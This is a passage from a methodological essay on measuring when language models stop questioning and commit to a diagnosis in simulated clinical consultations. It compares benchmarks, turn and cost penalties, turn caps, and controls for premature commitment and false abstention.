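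The paper's main result is that KnowGuard improves accuracy by 3.93 points while saving 7.27 turns. Both figures are correct, but they come from a comparison with the yes/no rule, which is the most accurate of the four baselines and takes by far the most turns. The large saving in turns applies only to that baseline. KnowGuard is about 8.7 points more accurate than the five-point scale but saves no turns, and it is 11.7 points more accurate than the numerical rule but takes 1.7 more turns.

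One of the turn counts is also uncertain. The main results and the ablation, which removes parts of the system, list the full version at 6.51 turns on ioCRAFT-MD. A third table, which varies the system's settings, lists the same configuration with the same accuracy at 5.51 turns. The ten other settings in that table range from 5.29 to 5.51 turns on this dataset, so 5.51 seems more likely to be correct. Using it would change little, raising the saving over the yes/no rule to 7.6 turns and giving a saving of about 0.3 turns over the five-point scale.

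### Putting a price on a turn

The table applies the formula *A* − *cT* to the results of the three confidence-based baselines on ioMedQA. It shows how much a ranking can depend on *c*, the penalty per turn.

| Price per turn, in points | Yes/no | Five-point scale | Numerical | KnowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.9 | 65.5 | 64.2 | 74.1 |
| 0.5 | 66.4 | 62.4 | 61.9 | 71.4 |
| 1 | 59.9 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 68.7 |
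| 2 | 46.9 | 53.0 | 55.0 | 63.3 |

The yes/no rule is 8.69 points more accurate than the numerical rule and takes 8.39 more turns. It therefore scores higher only if the penalty per turn is less than 8.69 / 8.39, or about 1.04 points. This means the yes/no rule is better if about nine more correct answers per 100 patients justify asking each patient about eight more questions.

If the same number of points is deducted for every turn, the five-point scale is never the best of these three baselines. It beats the numerical rule only when the deduction is less than 1.29 / 1.65 ≈ 0.78 points per turn, and it beats the yes/no rule only when the deduction is more than 7.40 / 6.74 ≈ 1.10 points per turn. Yet neither of the other rules beats it on both accuracy and number of turns, since yes/no takes more turns and numerical is less accurate.

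This is because a mixture of the other two would do slightly better. A clinic that used the yes/no rule for a random fifth of its patients and the numerical rule for the rest would average about 6.3 turns, the same as the scale, and get about 65.9% right, compared with the scale's 65.5%. Few clinics would want to mix rules this way. The scale could still be a sensible choice if the penalty for each turn isn't constant, for example if the first seven questions fit into one appointment and an eighth requires another.

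KnowGuard scores highest of the systems in Dang and colleagues' main table on ioMedQA when the penalty per turn is at most about 4.3 points. With a larger penalty, it falls behind the numerical rule without reasoning or repeated sampling, which reaches 61.74% accuracy in 2.51 turns. The case for KnowGuard on this dataset therefore doesn't depend on choosing a favorable penalty or baseline.

Applying the same penalty to every turn also treats the second question and the twelfth as equally useful. In Cupiał and colleagues' experiments, the second attempt alone produced 31% to 58% of the total gain over ten attempts, and the first five produced 71% to 87%. Those tasks involved feedback on wrong answers rather than consultations, but accuracy in MedRoundsQA also levelled off with more turns. If diagnosis works similarly, the average gain of about one point per turn between the numerical and yes/no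 rules probably averages over a few useful early questions and many later ones that added almost nothing.

### Leaving out the unsolved cases

The average number of turns can mislead badly if it covers only the cases a system solved. In an invented example, two systems face 50 easy and 50 hard cases, with a cap of 20 turns.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases solved | 50, in 4 turns each | 50, in 5 turns each |
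| Hard cases solved | 30, in 12 turns each | None |
| Cases not solved | 20, after 20 turns each | 50, after 20 turns each |
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Average turns, solved cases only | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Average turns, all cases | 9.6 | 12.5 |

B takes more turns than A on every easy case and solves none of the hard ones. Its average number of turns on solved cases is lower than A's only because that average excludes the cases B failed.

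*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) includes a measure with this weakness, "turns to correctness". In the task it scores, evidence about a cyberattack arrives in a fixed order over four to six turns, and the model names the group responsible after each turn. The measure is the first turn on which the model names the right group, averaged over only the cases where it ever does.

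In 78.5% of the runs, the model named the same group at every turn. For six of the eight models, accuracy was no higher at the last turn than at the first. Most right answers must therefore have come at turn 1, so a model that solved 8% of the cases could have almost the same "turns to correctness" as one that solved 44%. The smallest model, Qwen 3.5 2B, never named the right group, so the measure can't be calculated for it. Salimi and colleagues also report accuracy, which prevents the worst misreading, and the turn measure should never appear without it.

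Comparing systems only on the cases that both solved would remove the distortion in the invented example. A would then average 4 turns and B 5. But this comparison leaves out the other half of the test, so it can only supplement an average over all cases.

Cases can also go missing for technical reasons. Kimi K2.5 finished only 225 cases while the other three models finished about 500, so *DiagTrace* compares all four on the 225 they share. Interface failures and throughput limits caused the shortfall, so the missing cases are not necessarily the hard ones. If conversations had failed because they ran too long, limiting the comparison to shared cases would have removed the long conversations, which matter most when measuring length.

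### Turn caps

A cap on turns lowers the average number of turns for any model that would otherwise have continued past it. With a cap of 20, a conversation that would have taken 40 turns counts as 20. The cap can also change which model ranks first. DiagTrace stops after 15 turns, and AbductionBench's interactive tasks mostly stop after 20, so their averages aren't directly comparable.

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 of its 333 clinical cases. The model questions a simulated patient, uses tools to order tests and look up records, and then records a diagnosis. It passes a case only if the diagnosis is right and it has asked about every required topic, made every required tool call and met any conditions on those calls. Messages to the patient and tool calls both count toward the step budget. The table shows the percentage of cases passed under the default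 budget of 32 steps, under two larger budgets and with no limit.

| Model | 32 steps | 45 steps | 60 steps | No step cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 | 34 | 32 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 36 | 40 | 38 |
| Grok 4.7 | 22 | 50 | 38 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 | 22 | 14 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 26 |

Grok 4.7 ranked third with a budget of 32 steps and first with 45. It got 78% of diagnoses right at both budgets, but the share of cases in which it made every required tool call rose from 46% to 80%. The smaller budget seems to have cut it off after it had enough information for a diagnosis but before it had made all the required calls.

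But Grok's pass rate fell to 30% with no cap on steps, even though a model without a cap can do everything it could do in 45 steps. Some of the peak at 45 is therefore probably luck, unless the model uses its steps differently when it has more of them. Only Grok's gains at 45 and 60 steps were clearly larger than chance, with 95% intervals of 16 to 40 and 6 to 28 points. The other models showed no clear change.

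The experiment kept the limit of ten turns with the patient fixed, so it mainly shows the effect of allowing more tool calls. A test of abstention would also need to vary the limit on questions, and it should report accuracy separately for conversations that reached that limit.

### What counts as a turn, and what it costs

A model can take fewer turns without asking fewer questions by putting several into one message. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, by Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, measures this effect with a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The paper compares a version that could ask up to five questions or order up to three tests at once with a version that made one request at a time.

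The system got 83.9% of 56 cases right whether it requested tests in batches or one at a time. The tests cost an average of $5,084 per case in batches and $3,991 one at a time, presumably because each result could make the next test unnecessary. Requesting tests one at a time took more turns but cost less, so a score that penalised turns would have favoured the more expensive version. A fair measure of a patient's effort would count individual questions rather than messages, whether or not the evaluation allows batches.

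Questions and tests also differ in the effort they take. Asking the sleepless woman about her bedtime takes seconds, while a blood test requires a needle and a wait for results. Nori and colleagues measure this effort in dollars. Their benchmark turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into consultations in which the system can ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis. A run of questions counts as one visit and costs $300, however many questions it contains. Ordering a test ends the visit. Test prices come from the 2023 price list of a large US health system, and a language model estimates the few that are missing.

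One case shows why charging for tests can matter more than charging for turns. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The reasoning model o3, working alone, treated antibiotic poisoning as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering a test to confirm it, and reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795.

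The average results, with o3 as the model inside MAI-DxO, were:

| System | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cheapest of these three versions | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The 21 participating physicians averaged 19.9% accuracy at a cost of $2,963 per case, but they saw only the 56 most recent cases. They were also generalists and could not use search engines or consult anyone.

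Nori and colleagues plot accuracy against cost and draw the Pareto frontier, the line through the systems that no other system beats on both measures. All three versions of MAI-DxO beat o3 alone on both. Moving from the cheapest version to the most accurate costs about $85,500 for each additional correct diagnosis, while moving from the cheapest to the middle version costs about $117,000. The middle version, like the five-point scale on ioMedQA, is therefore never the best choice at a constant price.

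Dollars are easier to interpret than turns, because a hospital can compare them with other things it might buy. But prices vary between countries and hospitals, and they leave out pain, risk and waiting time, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. The method is also of little use for a benchmark in which the model can only ask questions. A consultation without medical tests costs $300 whether it has two questions or 30, so the measure cannot penalise a model that keeps asking after it has enough information. A benchmark could instead charge a small amount for each question and more for each medical test. It would also need to report the two counts separately, so that readers can apply their own prices.

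Later turns can also be less relevant to the answer than earlier ones. Salimi and colleagues used a judge model to mark each question or action in their interactive tasks as relevant or irrelevant to the right answer. The share of relevant actions fell from 52% at the first step to 25% at the last measured step for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Gemini usually answered within about eight turns, while Luna went on for up to twice as long.

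Only the longer conversations, which tend to be harder, reach the later steps, so the decline does not prove that models run out of good questions. It does show that length is poor evidence of thoroughness. Similarly, the physicians' shorter conversations in MedRoundsQA were not a sign of haste.

### Sampling error

Accuracy usually has a much larger sampling error than the average number of turns. In a test of 300 cases, an accuracy of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If conversation length has a standard deviation of four turns, the average length has a margin of less than half a turn. If the combined score deducts 1 point per turn, nearly all its uncertainty comes from accuracy.

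KnowGuard's lead over the yes/no rule was 8.65 points on ioAfriMedQA but only 1.20 on ioMedQA and 1.95 on ioCRAFT-MD. If Dang and colleagues' ± figures are standard errors, only the ioAfriMedQA lead is clearly larger than chance would explain. The saving in turns is far larger than chance would explain on all three datasets.

The penalty of 1.04 points at which the yes/no and numerical rules tie is also uncertain. On the same reading of the ± figures, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.6. The conclusion that the five-point scale is never best is even weaker, because the scale falls only 0.4 points short of the mixture of the other two rules and its accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4.

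Giving every system the same cases makes comparisons more precise. For each case *i*, researchers can calculate

*s*ᵢ = 100*x*ᵢ − *ct*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and *t*ᵢ is the number of turns. They then subtract one system's score from the other's on each case, average the differences, and estimate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling the cases. This takes account of the fact that hard cases tend to be both longer and more often wrong. If two systems with similar conversation lengths disagree about which cases they get right on 20% of 300 cases, the margin for the difference in accuracy is still about 5 points. At 1 point per turn, that is as much as five turns are worth.

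Researchers could make all of these calculations possible by publishing one line per case for each system, listing the number of questions, the number of tests, whether the conversation reached the cap, and whether it ended in a right answer, a wrong answer or a final abstention. Average accuracy and the average number of turns are enough to apply a different constant penalty per turn, but they can't show how scores would change under a shorter cap, or if the eighth question carried a larger penalty than the first.

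## Separating the decision to stop from the skill of asking

A model can do well in a simulated consultation because it knows a lot of medicine, asks good questions, reads the conversation carefully or stops at the right time. Only the last is abstention, and neither accuracy nor the number of turns measures it separately. Researchers can isolate it by rerunning the same cases with part of the consultation fixed or removed.

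| Control | Compared with | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| The whole case at once (full-information score) | The ordinary conversation | The total cost of having to collect the facts |
| The opening facts alone, with no questions | The ordinary conversation | What the conversation added |
| One question-asker with several stopping rules | Each rule with the others | Which rule has better timing |
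| The same number of questions for every patient | A stopping rule with the same average | Whether the rule gives more questions to the patients who need them |
| The conversation rewritten as a paragraph | The same facts as a dialogue | What the model loses by reading a dialogue |

The full-information score is also useful alone, as a measure of medical knowledge, because the model has nothing to ask or wait for.

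### What the conversation adds

Li and colleagues used all these controls on MediQ, with models from 2024. When they simply offered models the chance to ask questions, accuracy averaged 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than on the opening facts alone. It should have fallen between the score on the opening facts and the full-information score.

This is puzzling because the models asked no questions in most cases, so they answered from the same facts. Either they did very badly in the remaining cases or the new prompt lowered accuracy by itself. Running the conversation prompt with questions switched off would show which.

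Systems with a separate step for deciding when to answer did gain from the conversation. One way to express the gain is as a share of the gap between the two controls:

share closed = (conversation − opening facts) / (full information − opening facts)

Li and colleagues report that their best system, which used GPT-3.5, closed 51.2% of the gap, though the accuracies in their main results give about 45%, or (50.2 − 45.6) / (55.8 − 45.6). On the same cases, Llama 3 70B closed 9%, or (60.9 − 58.5) / (84.7 − 58.5). Llama was more accurate than GPT-3.5 under all three conditions, but its conversations closed much less of the gap. Closing half the gap is therefore a result for one system and not a general estimate of how much asking questions can help.

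Part of the remaining gap came from GPT-3.5's poor use of facts presented as dialogue, which a better stopping rule would not have fixed. Removing repeated questions from its conversations and rewriting the rest as a paragraph raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. This put it 2.3 points above its score on the opening facts alone, so the questions had collected useful information.

### Changing only the stopping rule

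In MediQ's usual set-up, the model's assessment of its own confidence also goes into the prompt for its next question, so a new stopping rule can change what the model asks as well as when it stops asking. To prevent this, Li and colleagues removed the assessment from the question prompt and tested every rule with the same question-asker. The rules still differed in accuracy at similar conversation lengths, which suggests that some stopped the questioning at better times than others.

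Written reasoning led the model to ask better questions but did not improve its decisions about when to answer. Accuracy rose when the researchers put the assessment back into the question prompt, and it rose more if the assessment included written reasons. In one example, the model noted that the patient had not mentioned any history of liver disease, then asked about yellowing skin and dark urine. Without a control that separated question quality from timing, the gain would have looked like better judgement about when to answer.

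Reasoning also made the model's confidence ratings more cautious and somewhat more accurate. It seems that more accurate ratings don't necessarily lead to better timing, at least when the researchers choose the threshold.

Comparing a stopping rule with a fixed number of questions tests whether the rule gives more questions to the patients who need them. Suppose that two questions settle the case for half the patients and eight settle it for the other half. A model is right 90% of the time once a case is settled and 40% of the time before that. If it asks every patient five questions, its accuracy is 65%. If it stops exactly when each case is settled, its accuracy is 90%. It asks an average of five questions either way, so the 25-point gain comes entirely from how the questions are divided among patients.

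### When the same evidence feeds both decisions

KnowGuard gives the model medical facts from outside sources before it decides whether to go on asking. Dang and colleagues tested the parts of the system by adding or removing them. These are the results on ioMedQA:

| Version | Accuracy | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| No outside evidence | 64.23% | 5.15 |
| Text evidence | 64.79% | 3.25 |
| Text and a network of medical facts | 70.66% | 3.24 |
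| The same, with ranking of the evidence | 74.29% | 6.53 |
| The same, with extra weight for facts about the patient's group | 74.12% | 5.40 |

Adding the network of facts raised accuracy by almost six points and left the average number of turns unchanged. The result on the skin cases was nearly the same. This is most likely because the facts helped the model to diagnose. In an example from the paper, the system finds a link between a class of HIV drugs and inflammation of the pancreas, which a doctor would need to know to identify the cause of the patient's abdominal pain.

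Better timing could still explain KnowGuard's higher accuracy, because the model could have asked some patients more questions and others fewer without changing the average. The ablation can't show whether it does, since the retrieved facts feed both the decision to stop and the diagnosis. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't prove that KnowGuard abstains better.

Ranking the evidence raised accuracy further but doubled the number of turns, so that gain may come from the extra questions. The last row is better evidence of improved efficiency, because giving extra weight to facts about the patient's group, such as adolescents, saved about one turn with almost no change in accuracy. Even here, the model may have asked better questions rather than stopped at better times.

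The figures in the table's first row match the five-point scale without written reasoning or repeated sampling, while those in the last row match the full system, which uses both. Comparing the two rows therefore mixes the effect of the evidence with the effect of these additions.

A cleaner experiment would keep the question-asker unchanged and give the retrieved facts to the stopping decision only, the final diagnosis only, both, or neither. If accuracy rose as much when only the final diagnosis used the facts as when both did, the gain would come from medical knowledge rather than from better decisions about when to stop.

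### When the model asks nothing

Another way to isolate timing is to release the case information on a fixed script, so that the model doesn't have to ask for it, as Fang and colleagues did with MINT. They tested 11 models with the question shown first and with it held back until the last turn, which separates the effect of reading a case in pieces from the effect of answering early.

GPT-5-mini answered 95.5% of the MedQA cases correctly when it saw the whole case at once, and 95.0% when the facts came turn by turn with the question last. When the question and options came first, only 76.5% of its first answers were right. Reading the case in pieces therefore lowered its accuracy by half a point, while answering early lowered it by more than 18 points. The small medical model Med42-8B lost ten points from reading in pieces and another 24 from answering early. Difficulty using facts spread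 over several turns may therefore be less of a problem for newer models than it was for GPT-3.5, although MINT's turns contain only facts, with no unanswered or repeated questions to distract the model.

In Fang and colleagues' plot for GPT-5-mini, more than 55% of answers came within the first two turns, and about four fifths of these were right. The model could see the options throughout, so some of this success may come from hints in the list and some from guessing common diseases. Med42-70B answered 99.9% of the time when it had seen only the question and options, with no facts about the patient.

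Fang and colleagues conclude that models which wait longer before answering lose less accuracy. In cases with nine turns, Med42-70B answered immediately and got 40.7% of its first answers right, against 90.7% with full information. MedGemma 27B waited until turn 7 on average and got 77.3% right, against 86.6%. But that 77.3% excludes the 46.7% of cases that MedGemma never answered, even after seeing every fact. Across all the nine-turn cases, its first answer was right only about 41% of the time, about the same as Med42-70B, so first-answer accuracy should be reported together with the false-abstention rate.

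The type of fact revealed also affects when a model answers. When laboratory results appeared at turn 2 of 10, GPT-5-mini first answered at that turn in 88.0% of cases where such results are central to the diagnosis, and in 45.5% of the others. Moving the results to the last turn reduced the 88.0% to 8.0%. Fang and colleagues call such facts lures. The percentages are consistent with groups of only 25 and 11 cases, but the drop is large.

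The lure affected when GPT-5-mini answered more than how often it was right. Across all 249 cases with laboratory results, about 77% of its first answers were right wherever the results appeared. According to the paper, holding back important evidence prevents a drop of up to 23.3 points, but that figure matches a comparison in which the question moved and the laboratory results came late in both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 92.4% right when the question came last and 69.1% on its first answers when the question came first.

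*DoC* (Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh, 2026) uses conversations led by someone else. The model listens to an emergency crew or doctor questioning a patient and, after every two utterances, either names a diagnosis or defers. Whenever it defers, the researchers also make it give a diagnosis. They then count how often the model deferred when its forced diagnosis was wrong or committed to a diagnosis that was right. This measure helps to separate timing from knowledge, because a model with little medical knowledge can still score well by deferring often.

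On 60 transcribed emergency simulations, Claude Opus 5 made the right choice 77.7% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 75.8%. When given the whole conversation, they were about equally accurate, at 80.0% and 81.1%. Claude's first diagnosis was right in 82.8% of cases, compared with 75.0% for GPT-6 Sol. This difference is probably due more to timing than to knowledge, but with so few conversations it amounts to about five cases.

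A clinician with emergency medical training read the same transcripts in the same steps. On average, the clinician committed to an answer after 19% of the conversation and was right 68.3% of the time, but accuracy rose to 90.0% by the end. People can therefore also form an impression early, and it does less harm when they keep listening and can revise it.

One drawback of the measure for studying abstention is that it counts deferring as a mistake if a forced guess happens to be right, even when the evidence at that point fits several diseases.

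### Swapping the questioner

The opposite approach keeps the questions and tests only the diagnosis. *Hx2Dx* first measures how far models' scores fall when they have to question the patient and order the tests themselves, instead of being given the full case. Each of the seven models lost between 24.8 and 36.5 points on the 1,000 cases, with partly correct diagnoses included in the scores. GPT-6 Luna was the best model with the full case, at 83.9%, but came third in conversation, at 47.4%.

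The researchers then removed the diagnoses from the transcripts of the best questioner, GLM 5.3 Flash, and asked every model to diagnose from those transcripts. Llama 4 Scout rose from 23.6% to 48.0%, and GPT-6 Luna rose from 47.4% to 56.3%, slightly above GLM. The difference between the best and worst models shrank from 32.5 to 11.4 points. Most of the difference between models in conversation therefore came from the facts they had collected.

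This experiment does not separate asking from stopping, because the transcripts both contain GLM's questions and end where GLM chose to stop. They also include GLM's written readings of scans and other images, which may have helped models that read images poorly. The length of the conversations suggests that choosing what to ask is the larger problem for these models. GPT-6 Luna used nearly all of its 50 turns, so stopping too soon can't explain much of its loss. Conversations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were also no shorter than those that ended in a right one.

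Even with GLM's transcripts, every model stayed at least 9.9 points below its full-information score. Some of that gap may be unavoidable, because a full record can include a biopsy result that nearly identifies the disease, and a doctor would order that biopsy only after suspecting the disease. The full-information score is therefore an upper limit that a conversation can't fairly be expected to reach.

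A model can also score higher in conversation than when given the case in advance, if the written case leaves out information. KlinikeBench compared the ordinary consultation with a single prompt containing the patient's intake notes. GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher in conversation, while DeepSeek-v4-pro scored 34.5 points lower and DeepSeek-v4-flash 46.2 points lower. All three had scored between 63% and 68% on the notes, so they would have looked nearly equal on a single-turn test.

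The intake notes cover symptoms, history and medication, whereas in conversation the model can also order tests. GPT-5.4's gain may therefore come from extra evidence, and its score on the notes isn't a true full-information score. The DeepSeek models' losses seem more likely to come from trouble with the tools, which has little to do with abstention, than from poor questions to the patient. DeepSeek-v4-pro's questions covered 87.8% of the topics that clinicians had marked as essential, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.4, but it made all the required tool calls in only 13.8% of cases, compared with 53.2% for GPT-5.4. Fang and colleagues also warn that the comparison changes how the model receives the information.

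In *DiagTrace*, the model has the diagnosis from the start, and one score is the share of the findings in a published case report that it recovers. On the 225 shared cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered an average of 66.5% of the findings, Kimi K2.5 66.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 65.5% and GPT-4.1 mini 57.7%. GPT-4.1 mini took the fewest turns, so stopping sooner may explain part of its lower score.

To remove the effect of conversation length, the researchers ran a fixed checklist of questions on 16 cases and cut it off after the same number of turns as each model. Kimi recovered 20.7 percentage points more of the findings than the checklist, and Gemini 15.9 points more. The advantages of Claude and GPT-4.1 mini, at 9.7 and 2.2 points, were too small to rule out chance. A checklist is an easy control to add to any test with free questioning, because a model that can't beat it hasn't shown that it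 adapts its questions to the patient.

Recovering findings for a known disease is easier than choosing between several possible diseases. The score also counts treatments and outcomes, which a doctor doesn't need to make the first diagnosis. A model that asked only for the facts that decide the diagnosis would therefore get a low score.

### Counting premature commitments

None of these controls shows whether a particular answer had enough evidence behind it. That requires marking, for each case, the point at which the known facts settle the diagnosis. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,050 published cases. The facts arrive one at a time, about 26 per case, and the model either waits or picks one of ten diagnoses, which ends the case. Three language models independently marked the first turn at which the facts rule out the other nine diagnoses,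 and the researchers kept only cases where all three agreed.

Any answer before that turn counts as premature, even if it is right. Qwen3-8B answered prematurely in 99.1% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 24.6%. Turning on thinking mode raised the rate to between 94.1% and 99.7% for all seven models tested with it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate rose to 97.3%, and the accuracy of its answers fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Comparing two modes of the same model gives more direct evidence against long reasoning than comparing separately trained models, although developers may have trained the two modes to behave differently.

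In cases where a model had originally answered too soon, Feng and colleagues also blocked it from answering until the marked turn and then let it choose freely. Accuracy on those cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 points across nine models. The models had enough medical knowledge to solve many of these cases but got them wrong because they answered too soon.

A low rate of premature answers can also come from hardly answering at all. Claude Opus 4.8 answered prematurely in only 11.3% of cases, but it never answered in 59.8%. Its premature answers therefore make up about 28% of the answers it gave. For a measure of premature commitment, the number of answers is the better denominator, with the false-abstention rate reported separately:

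premature commitment rate = answers given before the deciding facts were known / all answers

In a test with free questioning, the model can learn the deciding facts in any order, and several sets of facts may each be enough for a diagnosis. Clinicians would have to list these sets before the test. They would also have to consider every plausible disease instead of nine listed alternatives, so the model will usually have enough evidence later than in a multiple-choice version.

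A model that diagnoses the sleepless woman with major depression from the opening facts alone gives the correct answer prematurely. Where clinicians disagree about which facts a case requires, researchers can report the rate of premature answers under both a lenient and a strict definition. Cases that no question can settle belong in the false-answer rate instead, since any answer to them would be premature.

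Splitting the rate by whether the answer was right shows what accuracy conceals. In this invented example, two models each answer 100 cases:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, deciding facts known | 65 | 30 |
| Right, deciding facts not known | 5 | 40 |
| Wrong, deciding facts known | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong, deciding facts not known | 10 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Premature commitment rate | 15% | 65% |

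Model B got 40 of its 70 right answers from guesses, hints or common diseases, so it could do much worse on patients with unusual illnesses. When it has the deciding facts, it is right in 30 of 35 cases, compared with 65 of 85 for A. B may have waited for those facts only in the easier cases. If not, it has the better medical knowledge and would gain more from being made to wait. Most of A's mistakes came after it had the facts it needed, so a more cautious stopping rule would do little to prevent them.
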